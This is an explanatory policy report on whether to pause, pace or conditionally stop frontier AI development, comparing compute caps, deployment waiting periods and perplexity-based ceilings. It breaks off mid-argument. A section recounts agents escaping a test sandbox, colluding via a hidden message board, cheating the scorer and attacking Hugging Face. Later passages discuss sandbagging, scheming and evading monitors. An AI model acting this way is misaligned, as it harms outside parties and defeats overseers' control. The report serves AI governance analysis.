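# Whether to pause frontier AI development: the options between stopping and continuing, and how to judge claims about rivals

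## What pausing, slowing and continuing mean, and why the question came back in 2026

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of those companies have argued about whether that work should stop for a while, slow down or continue at full speed. People who want it to stop or slow down fear that the models are becoming more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control them. Their opponents answer that delay postpones the benefits or leaves the technology to those who don't wait. Both sides often talk as though there were only two choices, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same word to mean different things.

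In this report, a frontier developer is any company or state programme that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its rivals are the other developers, at home or abroad, whose progress affects whether it should slow down.

### Where a developer can hold back

A developer first trains a model by applying an enormous amount of computing power (compute, for short) to text and other data. Staff then test the model and start using it in their own work, which is called internal deployment. They use it for ordinary office work and for building the next model, where it writes training code, runs experiments and proposes design changes. The developer may release the model to the public within weeks, much later, or not at all.

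A developer can hold back at any one of these points and carry on at the others. Suppose a company finishes a model, judges it too dangerous to sell and keeps it in-house, which looks like a pause to customers. If the company uses thousands of copies to develop the successor, capability research (work meant to make models more able, as distinct from safer or more useful to customers) continues as fast as before, and possibly faster, because the compute that would have served customers is now available. A ban on training bigger models stops the next big run but still lets staff get more out of the models they already have.

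A full pause means stopping all work that raises frontier capability, including work on unreleased models. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast capability rises, without necessarily stopping it. For example, a developer might cap the share of its compute that goes to capability research, or wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build later ones. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop if one stated condition is met and to resume when another is. Continuing means doing none of these, though usually under safety rules that the developer wrote for itself.

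### Five blanks in the word "pause"

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. They still could not agree on what a pause was, according to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate. David Manheim, a participant, thought afterward that many opponents had argued against something supporters were not proposing.

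A proposed pause can be judged only once its advocates have specified which activity stops, whom the pause binds, what triggers it, how long it lasts and what ends it. The positions in West's debate differed mainly on these points. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developer would stop just before models became dangerous, for slightly less time than its lead over the nearest careless rival. A "regulatory" pause would last until an agency existed to vet frontier models. A "total stop" would bind everyone, with no fixed date for resuming, and might provide a few decades of extra time.

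The two best-known public appeals differ greatly under the same five headings. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, drew 31,810 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed.

| | 2023 letter | July 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity stops | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | None for now; the worry is automated AI development |
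| Whom it binds | All AI labs, with a government moratorium if they do not act quickly | Nobody; the request goes to the US government |
| What triggers it | Nothing further: labs should stop immediately | Left open |
| How long it lasts | At least six months | Left open |
| What ends it | No firm condition, though labs and outside experts should use the time to write audited safety protocols | Left open |

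The letter was loosest about how the pause would end. A lab that stopped in March 2023 could have resumed in September whether or not any protocols were in place. The Future of Life Institute reversed this in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which sets no time limit and would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The letter also covered only training. Labs could have kept using GPT-4 internally however they liked, and the signatories wanted them to keep making existing systems safer and more accurate. Leaving out internal use mattered little when models were poor at research, but it matters a good deal more now that they are better at it.

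The employees deliberately left most of the details open. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that there is a way to buy time if someone needs it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the signatories were not asking anyone to pause or slow down yet. This probably explains why they attracted a list of names that the 2023 text seems unlikely to have drawn. The list includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the request as companies.

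They said they went to a government because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But one of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, did not want to wait for a government. He commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that labs should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Sutskever was more guarded, commenting that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

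### What became of the first letter

The 2023 letter calling for a pause did not lead to one. Six months later, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the effort, blamed competition between companies. He still considered the letter a success because it had made worry about AI respectable, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*.

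Even people who wanted AI slowed thought little of the plan, so competition is only part of the explanation. The organisers of West's debate could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons. Labs probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might have stopped nothing. Chips would have kept improving during the pause, and developers would then have used the accumulated gains all at once (usually called compute overhang), whereas steady progress would have let them find and fix problems along the way. The companies most likely to obey were also the ones that cared most about safety, and they would have fallen behind the rest.

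Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a simpler objection to pausing in 2023, which was that researchers could have done little with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act in the world and were not capable of serious deception, so studying the risks of advanced AI on them, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are different, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. One can dispute his judgement about 2023, but it is an objection to the date of a pause, so a person who holds it can consistently support slowing down in 2026.

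### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave six days of on-site access to outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

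About 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own environment, had been using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept the results. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and some 700 agents joined in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that the researchers believe tighter security alone will not prevent a repeat.

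OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). They seem to have been fairly unrestricted within that period. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The damage was small, but where it happened matters just as much to the argument about pausing. The agents did this during a test inside the company, so a rule that held back only public release would not have applied.

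### The September call

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and a sharp speed-up in AI progress since roughly the summer. He feared that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He was explicit that this pacing does not mean halting training. His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do so, because some forms of coordination between competitors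 are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) collected the answers, which came the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Musk was among the most famous backers of the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz presents him as a convert who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

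The chief executives did agree that day, but they filled in hardly any of the five blanks. Nobody named a rate, a trigger or an end, and the only firm promise was Anthropic's, about evaluators. (Amodei offered more specific rules in November.) David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

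### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The speed-up that worried Amodei is called recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better AI models, which are then used the same way. The term covers everything from minor help with code to a loop with no humans in it. Developers mostly do this with models they deploy internally, out of public sight.

The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The range is wide, about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), and AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence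 that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR says that much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it through, without having seen the unredacted report. Capability grows from two sources, more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total; Cotra's guess is 2.5 to 3 times, which amounts to assuming that compute used to supply between a third and a half of the growth. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Let the two count equally, so that the rate of discovery goes as

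$$\text{rate} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute keeps growing as it did before, making discovery *k* times faster takes *k*² times the labour. Cotra rounds *k* to between 2 and 3, which gives 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she settles on roughly 10 times the labour today. Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about 12 times as productive. The agreement is only suggestive, because the formula is the simplest available and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

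METR's other measure, the time horizon, is public. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can run unattended for two hours or do any two-hour office job, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The tasks are mostly in software, with answers that a computer can check. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and some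 capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of press coverage. If that pace holds, horizons rise eightfold in a year, and a six-month pause spans a little less than a threefold rise.

METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

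It is much less clear whether any of this carries over to real research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, although the newest models had risen from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark figures are estimates converted from a different index, and he had little data from Anthropic, the company for which METR reports the speed-up. But if he is roughly right, people will remain the bottleneck for longer than Cotra's arithmetic suggests, which leaves more time to decide.

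According to Amodei, the time a developer can take is limited, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. The choice among the options therefore depends first on what rivals can do and how anyone would know. It also depends on what would make a developer stop. Several companies have written down findings that are supposed to make them stop, but Sacks's dare was in substance a prediction that, with money at stake, they would find a reason to carry on.

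## Ways to slow capability research without stopping it

A frontier developer that wants to slow capability research can give it less compute, keep its newest models out of it for a while, or refuse to build anything above a certain level of ability until its safeguards improve. By the end of November 2026, people had published fairly detailed proposals for all three, and Anthropic had begun trying a short delay itself.

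In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the AI policy writer Leicht (2026) expects the speed of AI to frighten politicians eventually. If no workable design for slowing it is ready by then, he thinks they will do something crude, such as shutting a lab or banning new models. He also distinguishes pacing from safety regulation. Someone who dislikes strict safety rules could still want slower progress, because it gives institutions and the people who defend computer networks time to adapt. Leicht suggests that even enthusiasts for fast AI might accept pacing as insurance against a crackdown.

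### Capping compute

A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research slows most of the process at once, because researchers need chips to test ideas, train models and run the AI models that now do part of the research. Chips are also much easier to count than ideas, and the company can use the freed chips to earn money.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, sets out a way to slow capability research without stopping it. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

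Most research mixes safety and capability work, and a company knows far better than a regulator which is which. Under the publication rule, auditors would therefore check that the company had published its code and results, rather than try to tell the two kinds of work apart. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all the compute and then give the findings to its competitors. The drawback is that staff won't want to run safety experiments on the company's real code and methods if they have to publish them, and experiments on anything else may be less useful. Under the proposal, the safety share would start at about 5%, small enough that little would go wrong if the company misused all of it, and rise to 25% once the rules seemed to work.

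The customer share also has loopholes. An outside firm could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer, or the developer could train on records of its customers' sessions. The proposal forbids both. Its modelling still assumes that the safety share will produce capability gains equivalent to another 5% of compute, which doubles the effective share for capability research.

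By November the project had moved to a single ceiling on capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

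The rest, 2% of compute before and 1% after, serves customers, but its output goes back into training. Counting it as capability work gives totals of 66% and 20%. Capability research shrinks to less than a third of its former size, and the shares for customers, monitors and other research each grow about 2.7 times. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company has more to sell in the short run, but its next model arrives later.

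Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI improves AI so quickly that progress is much faster than usual. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

One can check the size of that estimate by hand. Going from 64% to 15% divides the compute for capability research by about 4.3. Suppose the company's total compute triples every year. Then capability research is back to its old absolute size after

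$$t = \frac{\ln(64/15)}{\ln 3} \approx 1.3 \text{ years},$$

or about 16 months. The company keeps the methods it found before the cap, so the real setback should be somewhat shorter, and a year looks reasonable. (The sum leaves out the feedback from AI doing the research, which the project's own model includes.) It also brings out a weakness of any cap written as a percentage. After the initial cut, research compute grows as fast as the company does. Someone who wanted to keep progress slow for several years would have to keep lowering the share or cap the absolute amount.

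The obvious way to evade a cap is to call capability research something else. Larsen and Dean therefore count any work that improves capability, including safety work that does so as a side effect, and the AI models that assist with it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also argue that it is better to count harmless work as capability research than to miss actual capability research, though they think activities that need little compute can be ignored. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they accept a messier one so that companies can still do safety research and outsiders can still use the models.

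A company can also do capability research on somebody else's chips, which its own records don't cover. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic accounting method would not hold up under the pressure of a real slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might really be at 21%, which is well over the cap but still only about a third of the 64% it started from. Leicht is more sceptical. He thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, and that companies could game them fairly easily.

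### Making new models wait

A waiting period restricts which AI models researchers can use in their work, but doesn't limit their chips. After a developer finishes a better model, its researchers must keep using the older one for a fixed time. They can still work on the next model, but without using the newest one to help.

The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November centres on recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he also thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, so a ban would need a line somewhere. Amodei suggests that the law could draw it by making companies wait perhaps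 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models (quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.) Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. He said no specific security incident had prompted the delay.

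The AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer delay in August. Developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Alternatively, a regulator could set a level of ability above which no model may help with research, and raise it over time. The group sees benefits besides slowing research. A new model that has no part in the research cannot sabotage it, or shape its successor to share its own goals instead of its makers'. The public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers did, so the rest of society would have more warning. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much can also accept the rule, because if they are right, new models add little to research and the developer loses little by waiting.

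Enforcement is hard because an auditor has to examine what a model is doing inside the company and decide whether it counts as AI research. The rule ought to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could disguise capability work as any of these. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes some less obvious ways around the rule. If the new model is already on sale, someone outside the company could use it for research and pass the results in. The developer could also use a rival's new model, or run the restricted model on chips that the auditors don't know about. Because of this last possibility, he argues that even a waiting period, which doesn't itself limit compute, needs audited accounts of how all the compute is used.

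Amodei's wording leaves another gap. A developer that improved its models in many small steps might never produce one with "significantly greater" capabilities than the one before. An agency could close this gap by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed its waiting period, but the rule would have to require that comparison.

### Estimated delays

The AI Futures Project has put numbers on the waits and on Anthropic's postponed run. Lifland gives these median delays for two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work:

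| Measure | What the estimate assumes | AI research | White-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Starts January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | In force throughout the intelligence explosion | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Pretraining run delayed six weeks | Other research continues | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |

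In the last row, a six-week delay sets capabilities back by only two or three days. Researchers go on finding better methods while the run waits, so the model that starts training in January is better than the November one would have been. The company mainly loses the help that the November model would have given during the gap. Lifland calls the accumulated methods a "software overhang", and worries that they could produce a sudden jump once training resumes or leak to other developers in the meantime. Lifland also thinks the estimate for this delay is slightly too low. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons for the delay, and six weeks' work on those could be worthwhile even if capability progress hardly slowed.

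All of these figures come from one group's model, and Lifland describes those for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions with high uncertainty. He calls applying the wait to every incremental improvement a generous assumption. The group wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. That gives it no reason to exaggerate what a 60-day wait achieves, though it might be inclined to find mild measures inadequate.

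Compute caps and waiting periods also add time at different stages. A developer at full speed might need twelve months to reach models that write all of its code, and only two more to reach models that outdo its best researchers. A cap that made everything three times slower would add 24 months to the first stage and four to the second. Most of the extra time would come early because the first stage was longer to begin with.

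A three-month wait before each new model can be used for research would do little at first, because new models don't yet contribute that much and researchers can manage with the previous one. The wait would matter more later, when models do nearly all of the research and could otherwise produce a better successor every month. Each cycle of models improving their successors would then take at least three months, however capable the models became.

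The AI Futures Project would rather have the delay come late, when the danger is greater and the models are capable enough to help with safety research. It thinks that neither compute caps nor deployment lags put enough of the delay there, and that a regime built on safety cases could do better if it were run well. An early delay is easier to get, though, and depends less on a government still having the will to act at the critical moment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They were answering Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who prefers restricting internal deployment.

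How much progress depends on compute, and how much on labour, could change that ranking. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same kind of formula as Cotra did for the rate of discovery, but with Greenblatt's exponents, which give labour slightly more weight:

$$\text{rate} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

In the example where capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute, the rate of progress would fall to about 58% of its earlier level if human researchers did all the work, because their labour would be unaffected. It would fall to about 30% if AI models did all the work on the same rationed chips, because labour would shrink along with compute. A waiting period affects only the labour that new models supply, so the larger the compute exponent, the better caps look by comparison.

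Tadepalli thinks compute has contributed more to Anthropic's speed-up than METR implied in its report, which attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and when Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share drops below half. He concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger as a result. But his argument relies on how a sensible company would behave, and outsiders can't see how much compute Anthropic's researchers actually received.

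*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models experiment compute as the only input to better methods. Under that assumption, if compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons, the task lengths that METR tracks. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from a lasting limit on compute rather than from a waiting period. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, since it rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. Anyone who thinks such a runaway is the main danger will want a waiting period as well, because a limit on compute slows the last and fastest stretch only in proportion.

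The bottom row of the table could also change. If pretraining matters more than it does in the AI Futures model, a late run would set research back by more than a few days. The setback still couldn't be much more than six weeks, since it happens only once, but that would be enough to exceed the setback from a 14-day wait.

### Ceilings that rise in steps

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as human capabilities grow. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh if developers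 would actually have to stop at each limit until they met the condition, but the criticism is fair in that the statement doesn't specify the first limit.

A ceiling of this kind needs a measure of ability that several companies can use. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which Pachocki, its chief scientist, had put forward eight days earlier. A pretrained model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it did on the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave those tokens probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

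$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, about 1.39, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a "ceiling" on ability means a minimum allowed perplexity.

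OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, these figures correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a new way to monitor models, because he expects the current method, reading their written reasoning, to work less well as models improve.

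The first limit could arrive soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. The estimate of the break depends on a handful of recent models and a small test set, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's suggestion but accepts that it is possible.

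A more basic problem with a shared limit is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, since 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 is 1/8, but the first model has a perplexity of 8 on the word and the second has a perplexity of 2. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing perplexity per token would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Developers could fix this by scoring whole texts instead of tokens and by agreeing on a common test set, which they would all have to keep out of their training data.

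Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But after pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which they have the model try tasks and reward the outputs that score well, and loss does not measure what the model learns at that stage.

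Kaplan's figures make the point quite forcefully. Anthropic has an index that gives each model a single score for overall ability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, sets it against loss:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

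GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ greatly in ability. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but ranks third on the index. A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is stronger. Mowshowitz similarly reads OpenAI's own chart as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress therefore came from the stages after pretraining.

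Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its loss by changing what it trains on or how it formats the test. And if loss were the only limit, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". He would track several things together, including overall ability, skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much developers could still gain under a perplexity limit, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit can at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them. The developers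 of these models were also free to improve pretraining. Developers under a limit would push harder on everything else, so the limit might slow progress by less than half.

Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan are closer than they may appear in the exchange. Both would hold models below some level until safeguards catch up, and they differ mainly over how much to rely on loss as the measure. The choice of measure determines which kind of research slows down. Total training compute would be a poor alternative on its own, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, and perplexity at least reflects those gains.

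A stepped ceiling combines safety gates (standards a developer must meet before going further) with speed limits on how much progress may happen at a time. Leicht distinguishes between the two and would use both, along with limits on inputs, in sequence.

### Where the compute for safety should come from

The proposals to ration compute do not specify whether the chips for additional safety research should come from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two options. It models a company that divides a growing stock of compute between capability research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid progress. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes later catastrophes less likely. A regulator tries to minimize total risk, subject to a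 limit on how much service customers lose and a deadline for every capability milestone.

Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for the better models that come at the end. Taking compute from customers worsens their service now and doesn't delay new capabilities. The better choice depends on how much customers stand to gain once rapid progress ends. If they stand to gain a great deal, delay does more harm, and the compute should come only from customers. If they stand to gain less, some should come from capability research too.

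In Gan's baseline case, shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. If the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the risk accumulated over the whole period, both results correspond to cutting $H$ by a little under half. Gan assumes both starting probabilities, and the size of the reduction depends on how productive he assumes safety research to be, which nobody knows.

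The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. On the model's assumptions, nearly all of the benefit comes from the safety research rather than the delay. This conflicts with the AI Futures plans, which in the November example give customers most of the compute they take from capability research. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every milestone, so it cannot choose a long delay. Someone who thinks, as Lifland does, that safety needs many years would reject the deadlines before arguing about the allocation.

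Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before it knows which safety methods will work, unless safety work also advances capability. The AI Futures Project's publication rule was meant to address that case by requiring each company to share with everyone else anything useful it learns from its safety compute.

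## Stopping or withholding a model when a condition is met

A conditional pause lets a developer work at full speed until something specific happens, whereas compute caps and waiting periods apply whether or not anyone has found a problem. This is probably the easiest kind of pause to support, because nobody has to give up anything today and few people will defend building a model that its own makers know to be very dangerous. Even Amodei, who opposes a pause, writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that building AI safely was possible. That is also a conditional pause, although outsiders could not check whether the condition had been met.

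### What has to be true

The argument for stopping only when a condition is met has three premises. First, danger comes from particular abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, so developers can safely go on improving models that lack them. Second, tests can detect those abilities before they do harm. Third, a developer that has stopped can eventually show that its safeguards are good enough for it to continue.

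In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three skills: making progress on safety, evaluating risk, and restraining capability when necessary. A conditional pause needs all three. A company's willingness to stop doesn't help if it learns of the danger too late.

The premise about particular abilities holds up best for misuse. A model that can't help anyone make a pathogen is no use to a terrorist who wants one, whatever else it can do. The premise is weaker for models that act by themselves. The attack on Hugging Face required hacking skill, but also agents that were willing to cheat and had found a way to talk to each other. Testing one agent's hacking would have revealed little about either. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more problems of this kind as models improve, and lists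 swarms, long tasks and memory as causes that short tests tend to miss.

Detecting danger in time is even harder. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even some months ahead, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce far more capable systems. Supporters of the "surgical" pause had a similar problem in 2023, since they might not know when they were on the verge of dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten reported that they advised being very conservative about the date.

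A company could also cheat by training its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model a little on the tested tasks, which should bring out an ability it already has. They could also use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

This approach assumes that testing is safe. A developer has to build a model before testing it, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Some people in the 2023 debate wanted a total stop partly because they feared that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers or do damage from inside the test environment.

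Then there is the question of starting again. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* explains why a developer may find it hard to prove that a model is safe even if it is. The main worry is scheming, which means that a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Suppose experts are 80% confident that a model isn't scheming, and want to get the remaining chance down from 20% to 0.25%. The odds of scheming have to fall from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 400:

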